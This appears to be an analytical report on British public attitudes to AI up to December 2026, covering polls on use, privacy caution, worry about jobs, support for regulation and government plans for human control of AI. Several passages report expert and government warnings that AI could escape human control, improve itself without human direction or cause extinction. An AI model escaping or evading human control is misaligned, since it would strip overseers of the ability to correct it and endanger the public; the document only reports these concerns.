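In a 2026 YouGov poll reported by TechRadar, 42% of British adults, and 55% of those aged 18 to 24, said they would get rid of generative AI entirely if they could. But four in five people under 30 told the ONS that they had knowingly used AI in the past year. If both figures applied to the same group of young people, at least 35% of them would have used AI and also want to get rid of generative AI. That is only a rough guide, since the age groups differ slightly and the ONS asked about all kinds of AI.

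One respondent to another King's survey, in June, wrote that "although I use it every day I really wish it wasn't a thing", according to *The Imminent Burst*, an article in the King's student newspaper, Roar News.

The research programme Responsible AI UK (RAi UK) cites a poll by the communications firm Edelman in which 46% of UK respondents said they reject AI. Only a third of adults told the ONS they hadn't knowingly used it in the past year, so some of those who reject AI have probably used it.

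An American experiment found a similar conflict among student TikTok users. Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues reported in 2023 that these students wanted about $59 on average to give up TikTok for four weeks while other students kept it, but would pay about $28 to have everyone at their university, themselves included, give it up. The pressure to use something because others do is probably weaker for chatbots, because people use TikTok partly to keep up with their friends, while ChatGPT is useful even to someone whose friends have never tried it. That pressure may be stronger where people compete, as with essays and job applications.

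This explanation is much less convincing for privacy. Someone who stops typing personal details into a chatbot reduces what the company learns about them, whatever everyone else does. Some people also avoid products, including AI, on principle, even when it makes no difference. In the Tony Blair Institute's 2025 survey, as reported by the technology news site DIGIT, the ethics of using AI was a barrier to use for 28% of people. Lack of trust was the most common barrier, at 38%, followed by privacy and data security at 32%.

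### Using AI less, or more carefully

Worry more often leads people to limit their use of AI than to stop using it. The most direct British evidence is in *AI: the growing UK pushback* (Devlin, Stilgoe and colleagues, 2026), the report on the June survey by King's and Responsible AI UK. The polling company Deltapoll interviewed 2,055 UK adults for the survey between 12 and 15 June.

| Result | Share |
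|---|---|
| Deliberately limit the amount of AI they use | 42% |
| Think it would be difficult or impossible to avoid exposure to AI | 70% |
| Think AI has more risks than benefits | 52% |
| Think AI has more benefits than risks | 34% |
| Feel positive about AI | 29% |
| Limit use because of data privacy, security and compliance | 29% |
| Limit use because they prefer to keep doing work as they do now | 22% |

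Some of the 42% who limit their use are positive about AI. Members of Generation Z, the most likely to limit their use, are overwhelmingly confident that they know how to use AI. Devlin and colleagues conclude that people don't reject AI simply because they lack the skills. But Roar News lists poor prompting skills among the common reasons, along with AI not working as people would like, so a lack of skill may still matter for some.

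At least 12% of adults (70 + 42 − 100) think AI is difficult or impossible to avoid but still limit their use of it.

#### How many people limit AI because of privacy?

Privacy, security and compliance was the most common reason for limiting AI use, chosen by 29%, but it's unclear from King's College London's summary whether that means 29% of all 2,055 people surveyed or 29% of the 42% who limit their use. If it means everyone surveyed, up to 69% of those who limit their use do so for this reason. If it means only those who limit their use, the figure is about 12% of adults, and about seven in ten of those who limit AI chose only other reasons.

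The most common reason also mentions "compliance", which usually means following an employer's or a regulator's rules, and the second most common reason is explicitly about work. Some people who chose the first answer may have been obeying company policy rather than acting on their own worry. The survey is therefore good evidence that many people hold back from AI, but weaker evidence that they do so out of fear for their privacy.

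It is also unclear how much less these people use AI, because someone who has cut down from ten chats a day to five and someone who never much wanted a chatbot could both say they limit their use.

#### What people leave out

A question about weekly use doesn't measure what people use AI for or what they tell it. Someone who asks ChatGPT for recipes every week but never about their debts counts as a weekly user, just like someone who tells it everything. YouGov observes that concern does not appear to be stopping regular use, but concern could still have a large effect on what people use AI for.

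Grosse and Ebert asked weekly users how often they removed sensitive information from what they typed, for instance by changing names.

| Removed sensitive information | At work | In leisure time |
|---|---|---|
| Didn't use chatbots with sensitive information | 29% | 37% |
| Always | 22% | 13% |
| Sometimes | 20% | 13% |
| Rarely | 10% | 12% |
| Never | 19% | 26% |

About half of users in each setting either kept sensitive information away from the chatbot or always edited it out. Very few shared the most dangerous details. At work, more than 92% had never entered a password, passport number or bank account number.

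These figures may make people look more careful than they are. Grosse and Ebert point out that someone who asks a chatbot for help with depression may not think of this as sharing sensitive information. The sample came from Prolific, whose members may be unusually aware of data collection because they answer surveys for money.

Worry did not consistently predict caution. Answers to one of the study's two kinds of questions about concern predicted whether people edited what they typed at work, but nothing the study tested predicted it in leisure time. People may be more careful at work because the information belongs to a customer or because they could lose their job over a mistake.

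### What the British data can tell apart

In the British surveys, two in five people limit their use of AI, and about half of weekly users in 2024 took care with sensitive information. These findings are enough to reject the simplest version of the privacy paradox, in which people complain about privacy and then do nothing.

The surveys are less helpful for separating the privacy calculus from the idea that people see no point in acting alone. Under both explanations, people will use AI when it benefits them. They differ on which worries should matter, because fear of a personal loss should make people hold back, while fear for society should have little effect. Students and workers are equally worried about jobs, which fits this, as does the link between concern and editing at work. But students and workers use AI for different things, which could hide an effect of worry. Verian found that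 people who were very concerned about dependence on AI used it somewhat less, but they could have been thinking of themselves or of everyone else.

Resignation is the hardest explanation to test. Malki and colleagues found that far more people were unaware of the opt-out than knew about it and left it alone. But their results don't show whether those who knowingly left it alone had given up or didn't mind.

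King's and Responsible AI UK could test for resignation in their existing answers by comparing people who think AI is impossible to avoid with everyone else. If resignation is common, the first group should limit their use less than others who are equally worried. An experiment would be more convincing. Researchers could ask chatbot users how much it bothers them that their chats are used for training, show a random half how to switch this off, and check a month later who had done so. If most of the bothered users who saw the instructions switched it off, the main obstacle was not knowing how. If they left it on and said that switching it off would make no difference, resignation would be the better explanation.

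## Is worry growing, and what do Britons want done?

Worry about AI has grown in Britain since 2023, and much of the growth came before the prominent public warnings of September 2026. Most people want stronger laws on AI, but pollsters have rarely asked what they would give up to get them.

The best evidence of a trend comes from two questions that the ONS has put to random samples since November 2023.

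| Answer | November 2023 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI has more risks than benefits | 26% | 38% |
| Don't know whether it has more risks or benefits | 12% | 5% |
| Disagree that AI will benefit me | 14% | 27% |
| Agree that AI will benefit me | 38% | 36% |
| Neither agree nor disagree | 47% | 37% |

The share who expect to benefit barely changed, while the share who disagree that they will nearly doubled and the neutral share fell by 10 points. The simplest explanation is that many people who had no firm view in 2023 have since formed a negative one. But the totals don't show how individuals changed their answers. The figures would look almost the same if 12 people in 100 had gone from agreeing to disagreeing and 10 had gone from neutral to agreeing.

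The fall in the number of undecided people explains only part of the rise. Excluding "don't know" answers, the share who saw more risks than benefits rose from 30% (26 out of 88) to 40% (38 out of 95). Among people who either agreed or disagreed that AI would benefit them, the share who disagreed rose from 27% to 43%.

Changes in the ONS's definition of AI may have had some effect. The ONS asked the risk question in August 2024, when 25% saw more risks, and not again until June 2026. By then its examples of AI included self-driving vehicles, which may have led some people to think of car crashes and answer more negatively.

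That can't explain the recent change in the other question, because the ONS used the same definition in August 2025 and June 2026. In those ten months, the share of people who disagreed that AI "will benefit me" rose from 20% to 27%. The previous six-point rise had taken 21 months, so opinion seems to be worsening faster. But people can disagree without being worried. In June, 63% of people aged 70 and over thought AI could not have a positive impact on their life, and many of them may have no use for it.

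Ipsos' *Britain's tech anxiety reaches record levels as public scepticism grows* (2026) also found growing worry about technology. It reported that 62% of British adults feared that technological progress "is destroying our lives", seven points more than in 2025 and the highest share since Ipsos first asked in 1997. The share has doubled since 2013, but part of that rise may have come before ChatGPT, so AI may not be the only cause.

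Ipsos also found that the share who thought AI was having a positive impact on the world fell from 42% to 35% in a year, while the share who disagreed rose from 41% to 49%. In the survey by King's and Responsible AI UK, the share who see more risks than benefits rose less, from 48% to 52%.

### The warnings of September 2026

YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* came out in September 2026, after what the company called "a series of warnings" that week about the risks of AI. Like the ONS, YouGov reports that worry is growing, but the headline and summary don't show by how much, because they give no percentages and no earlier poll for comparison.

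The warnings were almost certainly those surrounding researcher Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic. He said that AI could cause human extinction and that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. Fortune (2026) reported on 9 September that two Anthropic employees had publicly backed some of his claims. One of them, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, put the chance that AI kills all humans at "greater than 10 percent within the next decade".

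The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio argued in Time, on the same day as Coxon's posts, that it was "not too late" to steer AI towards a safer path, according to BetaKit's *Are AI labs “gambling with our lives”?* (2026). Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who had long expected AI to develop fairly gradually and safely, now saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term, as Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) reported on 10 September. That day YouGov asked the public whether AI ending all human life was a realistic prospect.

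The ONS had measured a rise by 28 June, ten weeks before these warnings, so the warnings can't explain it. Ipsos published its figures on 11 September, but its survey covered many countries, so it had probably finished most or all of its interviews before Coxon resigned. The warnings may have added to the worry, but they didn't start it, because YouGov had found most Britons concerned about a threat to humanity as early as December 2025.

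In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, warned that AI could cause human extinction. Soon afterwards, YouGov found that the share of Britons who saw AI as a top threat to human survival had risen by 10 points in a year. ChatGPT had also come out during those 12 months, so it is hard to measure how much the warning changed people's minds. The share who expected human extinction in their lifetime had not risen.

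Warnings filled the news again that November, when Britain hosted an international summit on AI safety. This time, YouGov's *Public attitudes on artificial intelligence tend to be neutral to pessimistic* found hardly any change in what people first thought of when AI came up. Half thought first of its impact on everyday life, such as jobs and society, and 18% thought first of the risk to humanity's survival.

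### Worry about jobs

Worry about jobs is a plausible reason for the earlier rise. In ONS surveys, the share of adults who named employment as an important issue facing the UK rose from 31% in June 2024 to 41% in June 2025 and 54% in June 2026. But the ONS question doesn't mention AI, and people could have been thinking of redundancies or a weak economy. A poor job market might also make people more suspicious of AI, in which case the worry about jobs would have come first.

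The Policy Institute at King's College London asked directly about AI and jobs in its April 2026 survey. Opinium interviewed 2,000 members of the public, along with separate samples of 1,002 people aged 16 to 29, 1,000 university students and 506 senior decision-makers in businesses with more than ten employees. It weighted the general sample by characteristics including age, education, work status and past vote. This was the first round of a new tracker, so it can't yet show whether worry about jobs is rising.

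| View of AI and jobs | Public | Students | Employers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worried about the economic impact of job losses | 69% | 68% | 63% |
| AI will eliminate far more jobs than it creates | 57% | 55% | 37% |
| AI will create as many jobs as it eliminates, or more | 17% | 33% | 49% |
| AI will eliminate jobs so fast that it causes civil unrest | 22% | 34% | 10% |

Employers worry nearly as much as everyone else, but they are much more likely to expect new jobs to make up for the lost ones. They know more than the public about their own hiring plans. In April, 15% said AI was mainly replacing workers in their organisation, and 54% said it was mainly assisting them. When asked about five years ahead, 23% expected it mainly to replace workers. But employers can't predict the whole economy much better than anyone else, and some may prefer not to describe their own plans as job cuts.

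The 57% probably overstates how many people expect mass unemployment. Respondents had to predict either that "far more" jobs would be lost than created, with widespread unemployment, or that at least as many would be created as lost. Someone who expected a modest net loss had no suitable answer except "don't know", which 26% chose.

More people believed a gloomy forecast about jobs than a hopeful one. In May 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs within five years, though he has since suggested that jobs will change and adapt. His original forecast seemed likely to 56% of the public. Only 25% thought it likely that AI would eliminate about 90 million jobs worldwide but create nearly twice as many, a forecast that King's attributes to the World Economic Forum.

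Among parents with children under 30, 50% were worried about what AI would do to their child's career and 15% were excited. Among those with children aged 11 to 29, 30% had encouraged a child to learn to use AI tools and 29% to consider a career that AI seemed less likely to affect.

### Laws, a tax and a human in charge

In *What the UK public thinks about AI*, 85% of adults said the UK needed stronger laws to make AI safe and secure, while 10% preferred to rely on voluntary industry guidelines. Diffusion.Au and CPS Insights ran this survey, the UK AI Compass, in December 2025, and YouGov collected the data. The sample of 2,911 included extra people from some ethnic minorities and from marginal constituencies, and the researchers weighted these groups back to their share of the population.

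The wording makes strong laws easy to support, since hardly anyone would object to making AI "safe and secure". The report also tests political messages and advises campaigners on which ones work, so its figures are more useful than its commentary. It presents the 85% as the latest figure in a rising trend, but the earlier figures come from a different survey, by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, two British research institutes. In that survey, support for regulating AI did rise, from 62% in 2023 to 72% in 2024–25.

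Support for regulation is equally high among people with left-wing and right-wing views, according to the National Centre for Social Research's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), part of the British Social Attitudes survey. Digital skills and income may matter more than politics.

Britons are more divided over a tax on work done by AI. In a YouGov poll, 47% supported one, 20% opposed it and a third did neither. Between 55% and 58% of people who had voted Labour, Liberal Democrat or Green were in favour. Conservative voters supported it by 38% to 27%, and Reform UK voters were almost evenly split, at 34% to 31%.

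Much would depend on what counted as work done by AI. A company that replaces its call centre with a chatbot would be a fairly clear case, but one whose staff draft emails with Copilot would not. Many supporters of a tax might want it to apply only to the first company.

People also want control over individual decisions, with 72% saying they would never let AI act for them without approving each action. Companies could build this approval step into their products with or without a new law. On jobs, the King's study found strong support for government-backed retraining and tighter regulation (Horton, 2026, *Fear outweighs optimism as Britons brace for AI-driven job disruption*).

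Many of the people who want government to act don't expect it to succeed. In the Compass survey, 80% distrusted the government's ability to control AI, including 48% who did not trust it at all. In the same survey, 85% wanted stronger laws, so at least 65% of adults (85 + 80 − 100) held both views. These views are compatible, because someone can doubt that ministers will stand up to technology companies and still prefer a law to a company's promise.

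### Does support survive a cost?

Support for regulation mostly holds up when a question mentions a downside, but the downsides have been vague. The Compass survey offered six choices between safety and economic opportunity. On the four clearest, people chose the more protective option by ratios between three to one and seven to one. These majorities suggest that the 85% weren't just answering reflexively.

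Opinion was close to balanced on the other two choices, digital ID and patient data. The two sides were seven points apart on whether the NHS should share patient data with technology companies to improve services. People seem more willing to give up growth in general than a better health service, even though privacy is one of their main concerns about AI. The privacy calculus would predict this, because a shorter wait for treatment is a benefit people can easily picture.

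The Compass report cites a late-2025 Ada Lovelace Institute poll in which 89% said safety should take priority over speed, even if that slowed development. But slower development is a drawback only for people who want AI to develop quickly. In the Compass survey, 65% thought AI was developing too fast and 2% too slowly. 41% told the ONS that AI could not have a positive impact on their life, so they would not expect to lose much from a slowdown.

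YouGov's report on the AI tax mentions no cost. Companies might pass such a tax on to customers, or use less AI and provide a slower service. YouGov could test support better by asking one random half of a sample whether they support the tax, and the other half whether they would support it if it added, say, £5 a month to their household bills. If support fell from 47% to 40%, the policy would still have solid support. If it fell to 20%, most of the original support would have depended on somebody else paying.

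### Should government raise trust or make refusal easier?

The Tony Blair Institute regards low trust in AI as a problem that government should help solve. In its 2025 survey, 39% of adults saw AI as more of a risk to the economy and 20% saw it as more of an opportunity. The Institute argues that distrust can delay effective systems that would help people, citing genetically modified crops, which public opinion has kept to a small market in many countries.

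The institute wants "justified trust", which requires people to be confident that those who introduce AI mean well and that the technology works. It does not think advertising would be enough. It recommends concentrating on uses people care about, such as quicker medical appointments, and testing AI in real public services, then improving systems that cause harm or bring no benefit. It also recommends training, public events, stronger regulators and new rules where existing law has gaps.

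In July 2026, Kate Devlin of King's College London said people need "meaningful ways to consent to the use of AI", including a say over when it is used and a way to opt out where it matters.

Devlin and the institute both want trustworthy AI and accept some rules. They differ most over people who understand AI and its risks but still don't want it. Devlin thinks the system should accommodate that choice. The institute doesn't ask anyone to accept AI uncritically, but its stated aim is to speed up adoption, and informed refusal doesn't further that aim.

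Weekly use of AI in Britain grew quickly between spring 2025 and October 2026, while opinion of it got worse. These figures give little support to the idea that distrust is holding back chatbots, though use might have risen faster if people had trusted AI more.

The institute's argument is stronger for public services, where people often can't choose whether AI affects them. It gives the example of SyRI, a system the Dutch government used to look for possible benefit fraud. A court ruled that SyRI had unlawfully combined data from different sources, and the government shut it down. The court also warned that people might become less willing to share data. But the example also supports the other side, because the main fault was in the system, and persuading people to trust it would have made matters worse.

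Opting out also has limits. It suits worries about one's own data, but worries about jobs, fraud and misinformation need rules that apply to everyone. A patient could reasonably ask a doctor not to use AI to write up an appointment, and a search engine could let users turn off AI summaries. But fraud checks would be useless if suspects could decline them, and nobody can opt out of a job market or of other people's fake videos.

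### The government's position in December 2026

In January 2025 Keir Starmer, then prime minister, announced an AI Opportunities Action Plan that presented AI as a way to improve public services and increase growth. Under Andy Burnham, who became prime minister in the summer of 2026, the government has put more emphasis on safety. In early October it was still struggling to agree how far rules should go and which risks they should address, according to *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026).

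On 30 November, Burnham told the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question the prime minister, that AI was nearing a "dangerous tipping point" at which it could improve itself without human direction (Self, *Burnham*, 2026). He called on nations to agree that humans must always retain control over AI systems (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026).

He based the warning on a letter he had just received from the AI Security Institute, the government body that studies the risks of advanced AI. In the passage he read out (printed in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, Byrne, 2026), the institute said that companies were using AI to build their next models and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. It said it was "highly uncertain" how far the process would go.

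Burnham wants to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to negotiate a "Manchester Compact". The agreement would call for people to be able to intervene in AI systems, for companies to report incidents and for independent safety checks, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026). The government also plans cybersecurity reviews and legislation.

A parliamentary committee called for a British AI bill in September, but Burnham has indicated that international principles should come first, as Business Quarter reported in *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (December 2026). There is a practical case for this order, since the leading AI companies are mostly American or Chinese and a British law could do little about how they build their models abroad.

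But Parliament can regulate what those companies do with British users' data, and an international agreement does not change UK law until Parliament acts on it. The compact addresses the fear, shared by most Britons, that AI could escape human control. It would do much less about the privacy concerns in YouGov's October survey, because a company could report every incident and pass every safety check while still training on people's chats by default.
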